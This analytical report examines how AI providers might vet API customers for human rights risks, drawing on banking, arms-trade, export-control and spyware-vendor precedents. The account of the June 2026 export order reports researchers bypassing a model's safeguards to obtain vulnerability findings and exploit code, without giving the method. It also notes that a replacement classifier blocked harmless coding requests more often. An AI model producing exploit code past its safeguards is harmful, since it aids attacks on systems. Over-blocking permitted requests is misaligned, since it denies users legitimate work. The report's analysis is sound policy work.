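In April 2025, OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that use its API. It blamed "a small minority of developers" who deliberately broke its usage policies, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. Shortly before, the company had announced that it would remove accounts of users in China and North Korea it suspected of using its technology for purposes such as surveillance and influence operations. Misuse that threatens human rights was therefore at least part of the background.

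OpenAI has since expanded the process and, according to its *API Organization Verification*, may now ask for business verification, identity verification or both before a customer can use certain products or models. A business gives its legal name and address and, if OpenAI asks, a tax or registration number. It should also be ready to describe its activities or "intended use". OpenAI may compare the answers with official registers and run "compliance or risk screening", but it gives no criteria for this screening. Each individual can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for one person to open many accounts under different company names.

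On paper, OpenAI's verification covers much of what a bank asks a new customer. But a customer whom OpenAI does not approve can keep whatever access it already had, whereas a bank would have to close the account. A customer satisfied with the models it has may never encounter the check. Verification therefore makes OpenAI's restricted products harder to reach but does not identify all of its API customers.

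Anthropic has concentrated on ownership. It already barred customers in unsupported countries such as China and Russia, but Chinese companies were gaining access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled by owners in those countries, including any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) reports that employees of a company registered in an unsupported country may not use Claude even when they live in a supported one.

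Anthropic's ownership rule resembles a bank's search for the beneficial owner, although the thresholds differ. Under a US Treasury definition that Egan and Heim cite, someone is a beneficial owner if they hold at least 25% of a company or have substantial control over it, even without shares. Anthropic also refers to control more generally, so a 49% stake could still fall under its rule. Its announcement does not explain how it finds out who owns a customer, and a hidden owner is unlikely to disclose it.

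As a human rights measure, the ownership rule is crude. It excludes a Chinese-owned furniture maker but not a company from a supported country that sells surveillance tools to police forces, although Anthropic's usage policy may still forbid what that company does. However, Anthropic's main reason for the rule is good. The law in authoritarian countries can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even against its managers' wishes. Checking a subsidiary's ownership might reveal that risk when an honest statement of purpose would not.

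In April 2026 Anthropic also began to check the identity of some Claude users, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). The company Persona collects a photo of the user's passport or other official ID and sometimes a selfie. Anthropic said the checks applied to a small group of flagged accounts and gave them a way to appeal instead of losing access, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic's help pages describe a wider practice, in which users may also have to verify their identity to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks.

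Anthropic's identity checks can apply to API customers. Its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover API keys, require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests "to verify Customer's identity and use of the Services". The July 2026 changes described in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* include new terms on verification data, but they cover only consumer accounts. Other terms govern the data of customers who buy API access through the developer platform. A later version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* introduces "business verification" for a few unspecified uses. An organisation has to give its legal name, address and registration number, and its representative has to show ID.

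Anthropic can therefore check any API customer and has a procedure for checking businesses, but none of these documents commits it to using that procedure on API customers generally. Techzine reported that Anthropic had no immediate way to verify its users' identity when the June 2026 order arrived. The most valuable words in the contract are probably "use of the Services", because they allow Anthropic to ask at any time what a customer is doing, which an identity check does not reveal.

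### A real name and a hidden purpose

Identity checks help banks guard against criminals because criminals usually need to hide who they are. A state agency that persecutes people often has no need to hide, and a law may authorise what it does. A secret police force, for example, has a legal name, an official address and officers with valid passports, so it would easily pass an identity check.

Banking rules could even make a provider less careful about government customers. CFATF's text lists "public administrations or enterprises" as an example of potentially lower-risk customers. This is reasonable for a bank, since a ministry's money normally comes from a public budget. Banks do look harder at senior politicians, but mainly because of bribery. A model provider also has to consider human rights, and the same ministry may run the prisons. The text does warn that a customer who needs little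 checking at first may still need close monitoring later, and a provider would do well to follow that advice.

The duty to report suspicions also works less well for model providers than for banks. A bank reports a suspected launderer to the state, which can investigate. When a provider's customer is a state agency or its contractor, there may be nobody suitable to tell. The provider's own government might act against a foreign rival but is less likely to act against an ally or its own police. A provider could turn to a human rights organisation, but Anthropic's terms, for example, treat everything a customer sends and receives as confidential, with exceptions such as a court order.

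The market research firm, the monitoring company and the translation company from the earlier example would all pass an identity check, because all three are real businesses using their real names. The rest of the banking method is more useful. Enhanced due diligence includes a search of public sources, which would expose the monitoring company. An ownership check would expose the translation company only if the foreign government owned it. If the government were only a client, its name would not appear in the company's registration.

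The market research firm is the hardest to catch at the start because it told the truth. Only continued monitoring could reveal that it later changed its business, by comparing what the firm does with what it said it would do.

A provider should ask about purpose even though customers can lie, because it can compare the answer with what the customer later does. A bank can ask a coffee importer to explain payments that do not fit the coffee trade without first proving that the business is a front for criminals. In the same way, a provider that sees thousands of political posts coming from a firm that said it classified product reviews can demand an explanation without first proving that anyone has been persecuted. A false statement also makes it easier to justify closing the account and harder for the customer to claim a misunderstanding.

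This works only if the stated purpose is specific. A stated purpose of "data analysis" would cover both the reviews and the dissidents. A provider could also ask whose data the customer will process and who will receive the results, since those questions are harder to answer vaguely.

The comparison with banks is also limited because a bank learns a lot from the amount of a payment and the names of the two parties, whereas a provider's billing records show little more than how much text a customer processed. To notice a change of purpose, the provider or its software usually has to examine the requests themselves. Egan and Heim could largely avoid this intrusion because they only needed to count chip-hours. Zero data retention weakens the comparison further, because the provider does not store the requests.

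### Who loses access

Identity checks can shut out people whom human rights due diligence is meant to protect. In October 2026, several Russian passport holders complained that they had lost access to Claude after verifying their identity. *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes one as a paying subscriber living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a supported country. Others in Georgia and Armenia reported the same.

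These reports do not prove that Anthropic bans people because of their nationality. Its published rules concern location and corporate control, not citizenship, and an unauthenticated message to one user gave usage policy violations as the reason for the ban. Some users with Chinese passports told EconoTimes that they had lost their accounts, in one case after Anthropic had accepted the passport, while others said they still used Claude. That counts against a simple ban by passport, but the users may have differed in ways they did not mention. Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures by 12 November, so outsiders cannot tell how often it makes mistakes.

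The complaints came from users of Claude's own apps, but API customers could easily face the same problem. Many critics of the Russian government live abroad on Russian passports. A system that treats the passport as a warning sign would flag them as a risk because of the state they fled, while a Russian agency could avoid the flag by hiring a front company in a supported country.

People without suitable documents have a related problem. OpenAI accepts only an original, unexpired, physical ID from a country or territory on its list. An exile whose embassy refuses to renew a passport may have no other accepted ID, although some refugees have residence permits, which OpenAI also accepts. A government that wants to silence a human rights group may refuse to register it, which leaves the group without a registration number to enter in the form.

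Some people have the right documents but cannot safely show them. If a lawyer uses a model to translate the testimony of torture victims, a record linking the account to the lawyer's name is itself dangerous. Anthropic states that it does not train its models on identity data and that the verification company Persona, not Anthropic, holds the images. Anthropic can still view the records, for example to review an appeal, and will hand over data when a valid legal demand requires it. Someone could also steal the data by breaking into Persona's systems.

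A provider could check customers in tiers. Banks may let a new customer make a few small transactions before verification is complete, and a provider could allow limited use without ID in the same way. This would help an exile who needs a few pages translated, but also an officer who needs only a few pages about a dissident, so a limit on volume cannot be the only safeguard. It would be better if the tiers also depended on who the customer is and what it wants to do, with few questions for an individual who writes and translates and many for an organisation that wants to match names across millions of accounts.

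A provider can also limit what it keeps. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* stated that Persona had to delete the data in line with limits set by Anthropic and the law. The later version omits that sentence and says that Anthropic decides how long to keep the data. Neither version gives a number of days. A provider could delete the passport scan soon after the check and keep only the result. This would make it harder to recognise a banned person who returned under another account, or to review a disputed decision, but it is probably still the better choice for people at risk from their own government.

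Appeals, the remaining safeguard, are currently weak. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a verification result and that it gives no further details about a decision, though some customers may be able to appeal or try again. Customers who do not know the reason for a decision can hardly rebut it. Anthropic lets banned users appeal through a form that its safety staff review. The consultancy Forrester, in *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, expects that the fairness of appeals will be difficult to defend for so many users.

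Much of this harm is avoidable for API customers, because the provider has to identify the organisation that holds the account but not everyone who uses its product. The letting agency can show its registration papers while visitors to its chatbot remain anonymous to the provider. For an unregistered human rights group, a provider could instead accept a reference from an established organisation that knows the group's work. The provider's staff would need to be able to approve such an exception, which OpenAI's current process does not allow.

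## Can arms-trade end-use checks be applied to model access?

An identity check doesn't establish what a customer will do with its purchase, which is the main question in the arms trade. Some governments go back after delivery to check whether the buyer told the truth. Arms makers also need an official's permission to sell, whereas banks choose their own customers within legal limits.

### From application to inspection

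Suppose a European company wants to sell forty armoured vehicles to another country's interior ministry. It applies to its own government for an export licence and attaches an end-user certificate signed by the ministry. The certificate describes the vehicles and their intended use, and typically includes a promise not to pass them on without the exporting government's consent. Some exporting governments also require the buyer to agree to later inspections.

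Officials then assess the risk. They can ask their embassy about the ministry, read reports on how its police treated the last protests, and compare the order with the size of the force, since a force of 200 officers has little need for 40 armoured vehicles. They may refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions. After delivery, embassy staff can visit the depot and count the vehicles, but many governments never do this and rely on the certificate alone.

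The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, sets minimum standards for authorising arms transfers in the states that have joined it. Under Article 6, a state may never authorise a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or the state's other treaty obligations. It must also refuse if it knows the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks on civilians.

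If Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty does not rule out an export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of human rights or humanitarian law. The state must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains after any measures to reduce the danger. The treaty does not define "overriding", so a government that wants to approve a sale can argue that the benefit to security outweighs the risk. Article 7 also encourages states to reassess a licence if they learn relevant new information.

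Under the second criterion of the European Union's rules for arms exports, Common Position 2008/944, a member state must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the equipment for internal repression, which includes torture, arbitrary detention and summary execution. The state must refuse even if the export would benefit security. Among other things, officials look for evidence that the proposed user has already used similar equipment for repression.

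Neither text covers an ordinary foundation model, because the treaty deals with conventional weapons, from battle tanks to small arms, and the Common Position deals with military equipment. A provider could still adopt the European test as its own rule. Of the three customers in the earlier example, the company that sells monitoring software to police would fail the test, because police had used its previous product to arrest peaceful protesters. The test would require the provider to refuse that sale, whereas the UN Guiding Principles leave more to the provider's judgement.

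### Checks after delivery

Under Blue Lantern, a State Department programme for commercially sold American arms, embassy staff contact or visit foreign buyers before the department grants a licence or after the goods arrive. A check is unfavourable if, for example, the buyer denies having placed the order, cannot account for the goods or has passed them on without permission. Because the department checks only a small fraction of its licences, mainly ones that look risky, the share of unfavourable results is a poor estimate of the rate across all arms exports.

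End-use checks in the arms trade are mainly designed to detect diversion, where goods go to someone other than the approved buyer. An interior ministry that bought forty vehicles and still keeps them all in its own depot would normally pass, even if it had driven them at protesters the week before. For a model provider, abuse by the declared customer is at least as serious as diversion, so its checks would also need to cover how the customer uses the model.

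Diversion can happen with software too. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the American law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes a case against Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design tools. One of its customers, Central South CAD Center, was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. The university was on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified American goods and technology. According to BIS, the US export control bureau, Cadence had reason to know who the customer was.

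Cadence's legal team eventually spotted the warning signs and worked to end the relationship, but the company then exported to another organisation associated with the same customer. It admitted 61 violations of the export rules, pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. A provider could easily make the same mistake if it closes an abusive customer's account without looking for related ones. The case also shows that the US government will punish a software seller for failing to follow up on warning signs, though the concern here was a foreign military rather than repression.

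### A catch-all for surveillance tools

Chip design software is a dual-use item, meaning it has both civil and military uses. Governments list the dual-use goods, software and technology that need an export licence, and use catch-all controls for some unlisted items. Most catch-all controls concern weapons of mass destruction or foreign armed forces, but the EU has one that concerns human rights.

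Under Article 5 of EU Regulation 2021/821, an exporter of an unlisted cyber-surveillance item needs a licence if its national authority informs it that the item is or may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. If the exporter learns through its own due diligence that the item is intended for such a use, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

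A firm could try to avoid this duty by never looking into its customers, but under the European Commission's guidelines of October 2024, an exporter has to take steps to learn enough to assess the risk of abuse. The mere possibility of abuse does not amount to awareness. The exporter should examine what the item can do, who will receive it and how that recipient might misuse it, and then plan how to prevent the harm.

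These checks apply to a foundation model only if it meets the regulation's definition of a cyber-surveillance item, which must be "specially designed" to enable the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. A model that summarises dissidents' posts and matches their accounts does analyse such data, and the dissidents would probably not know. It is harder to show that the model was "specially designed" for this. Under the guidelines, covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the product's development, though it need not be the only possible use.

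A general-purpose model does not meet this definition, because its developer built it to write, translate, program and answer questions. Its usefulness for surveillance is a by-product of its ability to read. The monitoring company's software probably does meet the definition, because the company designed it to identify people from their online activity without their knowledge. If the company exported the software from the EU, it would have the duties under Article 5, but the model's provider would not.

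The answer could change if the provider adapted the model. Suppose an intelligence agency asks for a version trained to link anonymous accounts to real names, and the provider builds it. Covert surveillance is then arguably the main purpose of that version, even though the original model had no such purpose. A provider that does custom work for security agencies should therefore not assume it is protected because its main product is general-purpose.

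The definition is narrow for a good reason, since a broader one might require an exporter to consider the human rights record of everyone who buys a database or a spreadsheet. But the test depends on what the developer intended, and most of the danger from a general-purpose model comes from the customer. The OECD's guidance on AI handles this better because it treats a high-risk end user as a reason for concern even when the product's design is not.

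The regulation also applies only to exports from the EU. It would not apply to a French provider that sold model access to a French police force, or to an American provider that served a customer in Asia from computers in the United States.

The US State Department's guidance of September 2020 fits model access better. It covers products and services with surveillance capabilities, whether or not the developer intended them, in transactions linked to foreign governments. Under the guidance, companies should examine how a government could misuse the product, the government's human rights record, and whether its laws protect people against unlawful surveillance. They should then reduce the risk through product design and contract terms, watch for misuse after the sale, and give people a way to complain. But the guidance is voluntary and does not cover sales to the US government.

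### Is an answer an export?

Export controls can apply to model access only if something is exported, and a customer who uses an API never receives the model. For years, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that this kind of access was not an export. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, it concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. In 2011, it applied the same reasoning to find that a cloud company did not need export licences for foreign nationals who administer its computers.

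BIS reaffirmed its position in 2014, including for software that users run remotely without downloading it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the Washington law firm Wiley, explains that under this position a company could host commercial or dual-use software on an American server and let people abroad use it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. An ordinary API customer meets these conditions.

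Many members of Congress evidently thought BIS needed new powers to control such access. The Remote Access Security Act would give it authority over remote access to items that its export rules already cover. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill was still before the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's tracker of the same name.

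The bill could make a human rights check possible, but would not itself create one. Under American export law, controls may serve foreign policy aims that include protecting human rights. BIS could therefore try to use the new authority against customers who repress people, but it would first have to establish that the model is an item under its rules.

EU law probably leads to the same conclusion as the American opinions, that using a model remotely does not export it. Under Regulation 2021/821, exporting includes electronically sending software or technology, or making it available, to someone outside the EU. Letting someone in Cairo download a model from a server in Paris is therefore an export, but the software stays in Paris if they can only send questions and receive answers. Some doubt remains because the regulation has no specific provision on remote use and national authorities apply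 it. An answer could also contain controlled technology itself, such as instructions for making a listed component, but a list of a government's critics would not count.

The EU also controls some technical services, a category that might describe model access better. These controls concern listed items and uses connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes, and do not cover the repression addressed in Article 5. The EU therefore has a human rights ground for refusing an export but no clear way to apply it to a hosted model.

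### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the US government treated model access as an export. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

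On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had used these letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, usually to restrict sales to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

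Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries. Officials feared that such agencies in China, Russia and other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

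Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Even a passport check on each account holder would not have covered the people who use API customers' products. The letting agency from the earlier example would have had to ask visitors to its chatbot for their nationality. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a company might also have to control access by foreign employees and contractors who reached the models indirectly, such as through a sales platform or coding tool.

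On 18 June, four House members from both parties questioned the order, asking Lutnick for the factual basis of the military intelligence claim and whether other public models had the same capability. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), also asked whether the department had followed the public notice and interagency procedure for new controls on emerging technology. In later tests by Anthropic, several less capable models, including ones from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, which partly answered the question about other models.

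Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in the United States with employees in Canada, had built its legal technology platform around Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, and it planned to seek an injunction against it, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

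The government began to relax the order before the court decided. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The exemption included the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Fable 5, the model most customers used, remained unavailable.

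On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including the licence requirement for giving access to foreigners inside the United States. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him referring to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and more information about misuse.

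Legion dropped its lawsuit after access returned, and no court decided the question the case raised. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, quotes Shutzer, one of its lawyers, as saying that the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

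### Was the order lawful?

The main legal dispute is over what counts as a "release". Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, which is called a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), architecture or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology.

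The government could reply that answers do reveal something about a model. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a large number of another model's answers, and the new model acquires some of the other's abilities. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to Claude. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Recovering source code this way is possible but laborious, and the deemed-export rule still explicitly excludes the version that a computer runs. The comparison seems sound for a customer who sends a few hundred requests, but weaker for one who systematically extracts a model's abilities, because that customer may obtain much of what the controls are meant to protect.

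The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that an individual answer might count as technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This avoids the dispute over release, since the customer clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick's order covered the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help to develop. The theory would be of little use for human rights anyway, because a summary of an exile's social media posts can put that person in prison without containing any controlled technology.

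The military intelligence provision concerns a limited group of countries, but Lutnick used it to require licences for people from everywhere, including close allies. The order may therefore have been too broad even if model access is an export. Just Security and Mayer Brown both describe the order's reach as unprecedented.

The US government can also use sanctions law, which covers services more easily. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. The government can also sanction people and organisations for serious human rights abuse, and American providers generally may not serve anyone under these sanctions. But this works only after the government has named the abuser, and the essay notes that an exemption for "informational materials" might protect a model's answers from some controls.

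### Consequences for human rights controls

The June order was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to a leading AI model. It worked, at least with a provider that chose to comply and negotiate. A government that wanted to curb repression could in principle send a similar letter about a ministry or a surveillance company. That would be easier to obey than a ban on all foreign nationals, because the provider would know whose account to close, unless the customer had bought access through a reseller or under a false name.

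However, nobody has shown that such a letter would be lawful, and the grounds Lutnick chose would not fit it well. An interior ministry that tracks its own citizens is not necessarily a military intelligence agency, and the provision may not cover its country. Lutnick's letter was also not based on any particular customer's behaviour. Anthropic solved the problem by improving a classifier that recognises dangerous hacking requests. That would not help against the market research firm, because its requests contain nothing dangerous in themselves.

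The procedure would also need to change. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review. He explained that "is informed" letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The State Department would normally contribute much of the government's knowledge about repression abroad. A human rights control that bypassed it would depend on BIS, whose main expertise is in technology and trade.

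Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not use the voluntary review created by President Trump's executive order of 2 June. The review lets developers show the government a model up to 30 days before release. It focuses on hacking and national security, so it gives officials no obvious occasion to ask whether a customer is persecuting someone.

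Since June, BIS has returned to controlling computing power. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide certain customers with computing power above a threshold equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

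The rule narrows the old position that remote access is outside the export rules but, according to Wiley, does not entirely overturn it. It has little to do with API customers who abuse human rights, since a police force can ask a hosted model to summarise thousands of posts without renting anything like 750 chips. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions on American technology.

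The November rule also formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have controlled the export of some models' weights. Anyone who wants a legal human rights check on hosted models would therefore have to build it largely from scratch. Providers can copy some of the arms trade's methods without waiting for a law.

### What a provider could borrow

The end-user certificate is the easiest part of arms-trade checks to copy. The AI Diffusion Rule contained a short version for chip buyers, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). An authorised person had to sign and date the certificate, promising that the buyer would not pass the chips to prohibited users or uses, or use them to train certain models for companies based outside approved countries. A model provider could likewise have high-risk customers sign their statement of purpose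 and promise to report any change.

The certificate would not stop a determined liar. Miller & Chevalier mention falsified end-user statements among the methods in recent American enforcement cases. It also would not have stopped the market research firm at the start, because the firm's first statement was true. But once the firm began working for the ministry, it would have had to tell the provider or break a specific promise. A named manager may also hesitate to sign a false declaration that a junior developer would have accepted with a click.

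The arms trade's assessment of destinations also carries over, with some changes. An armoured vehicle has a delivery address, but a customer registered in Dublin can send requests from Singapore and pass the results to a ministry elsewhere, so a provider should ask where the people affected live and give less weight to the billing address. The European criterion is a good starting point because it considers the proposed user's past conduct as well as the country. Under that criterion, a hospital in an authoritarian state could use a model, while the state's interior ministry would face much closer scrutiny.

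Government lists can help with this assessment, but a provider should not rely on them alone. S&P Global cites a CSIS finding that BIS added no organisations to its export blacklist between October 2025 and July 2026, the longest gap since 2008. A surveillance company that began working for an abusive police force during those months would not have been added to the list. Reports from human rights organisations and journalists are likely to be more up to date, but the provider has to read them and decide whether they are reliable.

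The third part worth copying is checks after the sale, which a provider can in some ways carry out more easily than an embassy. It does not need a visa, and it can repeat the check whenever the customer's use changes. It can ask the customer to demonstrate the product, explain a sudden rise in requests or show a contract with a new client, and it can suspend access if the customer refuses. American officials have already imposed a similar requirement for certain chips exported to China. Under a condition in the Federal Register, the recipient must use rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

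Physical inspection of goods cannot be applied to model access because no goods are shipped. An inspector would have to find out how the customer uses the model's answers, which may be in a police database or on an officer's desk. A provider could visit the office of a private company that had agreed to it, but a secret police force is very unlikely to let an American company read its files.

Requiring a government licence for each sale is also impractical. Customers open API accounts in minutes, change their products every few weeks and often serve many other businesses. If officials had to approve every new use, small companies would have to wait for permission to summarise product reviews, and officials would have less time to review police contracts. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS was already taking longer to process applications in 2025 and early 2026. Licences might still be worth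 considering for a few large sales, such as a model adapted for a foreign intelligence agency.

Without licences, nobody outside the provider would have to approve a sale, and the provider's own checks can hardly replace that outside review. Governments do sometimes approve arms sales for the sake of jobs or alliances, but the official who reads the end-use certificate does not personally profit from the sale. A provider that assesses its own customer loses revenue if it refuses, and the certificate, the assessment and the later checks would all depend on that provider.

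## What did spyware vendors' own human rights checks achieve?

Spyware vendors have assessed their own customers for years. They sell governments software that secretly infects a phone and copies its messages, photos and location. Several have promised not to supply governments that would use it against their critics, and one built its checks around the UN Guiding Principles. Leaks, lawsuits and examinations of infected phones let us compare those promises with what the vendors did.

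### NSO Group's checks on paper

NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, makes Pegasus, the best-known spyware. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that someone had tried to install Pegasus on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. NSO adopted a human rights policy in September 2019 and a due diligence procedure in April 2020.

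NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) describes an elaborate procedure for vetting customers. When sales staff find a possible customer, the compliance team scores the country from 1 to 100, using nine public indices that cover areas such as press freedom, corruption and the rule of law. NSO does not deal with countries that score below 25, a threshold it raised from 20 in 2021, and it keeps a list of 58 countries where it will not do business. The team also grades the deal on factors such as the product, the type of agency and the length of the contract. The two results determine how closely NSO examines the customer. For the riskiest deals, it may hire investigators, obtain a legal opinion on local surveillance law and interview the agency.

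NSO's contract allows customers to use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime. It bars them from targeting people for their political opinions and requires them to cooperate if NSO investigates them. NSO repeats its due diligence every year and can shut down a customer's system remotely with a "kill switch" that the customer cannot reverse. These measures are far more specific than what OpenAI has published about how it screens API customers for risk.

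NSO has published some results too, although its latest report contains hardly any:

| NSO's report | New deals refused over human rights | Customers cut off after investigations |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 15% in the year to April 2021 | Five since 2016 |
| 2023 | About 10% since 2021 | Six suspended or terminated |
| 2024 | Worth more than $20 million | One |
| 2025 (published January 2026) | No figure | No figure |

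The Jerusalem Post quoted the 15% figure from the first report. The last two rows come from *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026).

The refusals in the 2023 report made up about 35% of the value of the deals under consideration, so NSO apparently turned down some large ones. But the company doesn't name the governments it refused or accepted, and outsiders can't check the figures. The refusal rate also depends on which deals the sales staff put forward.

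NSO had 56 customers in 31 countries. Six of them, roughly one in ten, had passed its checks and later lost access over suspected misuse. NSO put the lost revenue at $57 million, an average of $9.5 million per customer. So the company sometimes gave up substantial income, but only after it had sold Pegasus to agencies that its checks were supposed to keep out.

At NSO, the people who approved sales had an interest in making them. The management committee, which reviewed every deal, consisted of the chief executive, the head of the business division and the general counsel. A second committee could veto risky deals, but its five members included the chief executive, the general counsel and Omri Lavie, one of NSO's founders. NSO described only one of the five as independent.

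### What NSO could see, and what others found

NSO says it does not know whom its customers target and has no live view of how they use Pegasus. The system logs what each operator does, including which phones they target, and customers cannot alter the log. However, NSO looks at the log only when it has a reason to investigate and the customer gives permission. A customer who refuses to cooperate may lose access.

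Court filings that became public in November 2024 weaken NSO's argument that it merely licenses a tool that other people operate. Lawyers for WhatsApp, which was suing NSO, cited testimony from NSO's own staff and argued that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. This does not prove that anyone at NSO knew the targets' names.

Between January 2021 and the end of 2023, NSO received 39 reports of possible misuse and opened 19 investigations. It acknowledges that the "vast majority" of recent allegations came from outside the company, mainly from journalists and human rights groups. NSO apparently uncovered little misuse through its contracts and annual reviews.

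The outsiders worked mostly by examining phones, because an infection can leave traces. In 2019 Amnesty International found that someone had used NSO's spyware against two Moroccan activists, Maati Monjib and Abdessadak El Bouchattaoui. Amnesty recalled the case in *NSO Group's new transparency report is "another missed opportunity"*, where it compared NSO's 2021 report to a sales brochure. Less than three weeks after NSO's report came out, a group of news organisations began publishing the Pegasus Project, an investigation based on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. The journalists believed that NSO's customers had selected the numbers as possible targets, which NSO denied. A number on the list did not prove an infection, but Forbidden Stories, which coordinated the investigation, reports in *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group* that it documented misuse in India, Mexico, Azerbaijan,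 Morocco, Saudi Arabia and Hungary.

NSO wrote in 2023 that reports of misuse had fallen significantly, and it credited its compliance work. That may be partly true, since it had dropped several bad customers. But the number of reports also depends on how many phones researchers examine and how hard the spyware is to detect. NSO's checks, which it had described as industry-leading, did not prevent all misuse. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Amnesty found in February 2025 that someone had used NSO's Pegasus spyware against two Serbian journalists, the third time in two years that it had documented such targeting of Serbian civil society.

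### A blacklist and a lawsuit

In November 2021 the US government put NSO on the Entity List, its export blacklist. The Commerce Department said NSO had supplied spyware to governments that used it to target journalists, activists and officials, among others. The Intercept (2023) called the listing an existential threat to the company, which had spent $1.5 million on lobbying the previous year, more than the Israeli government. The listing probably gave NSO a stronger incentive to improve its checks than anything in its human rights policy, although NSO could also respond by improving its public relations.

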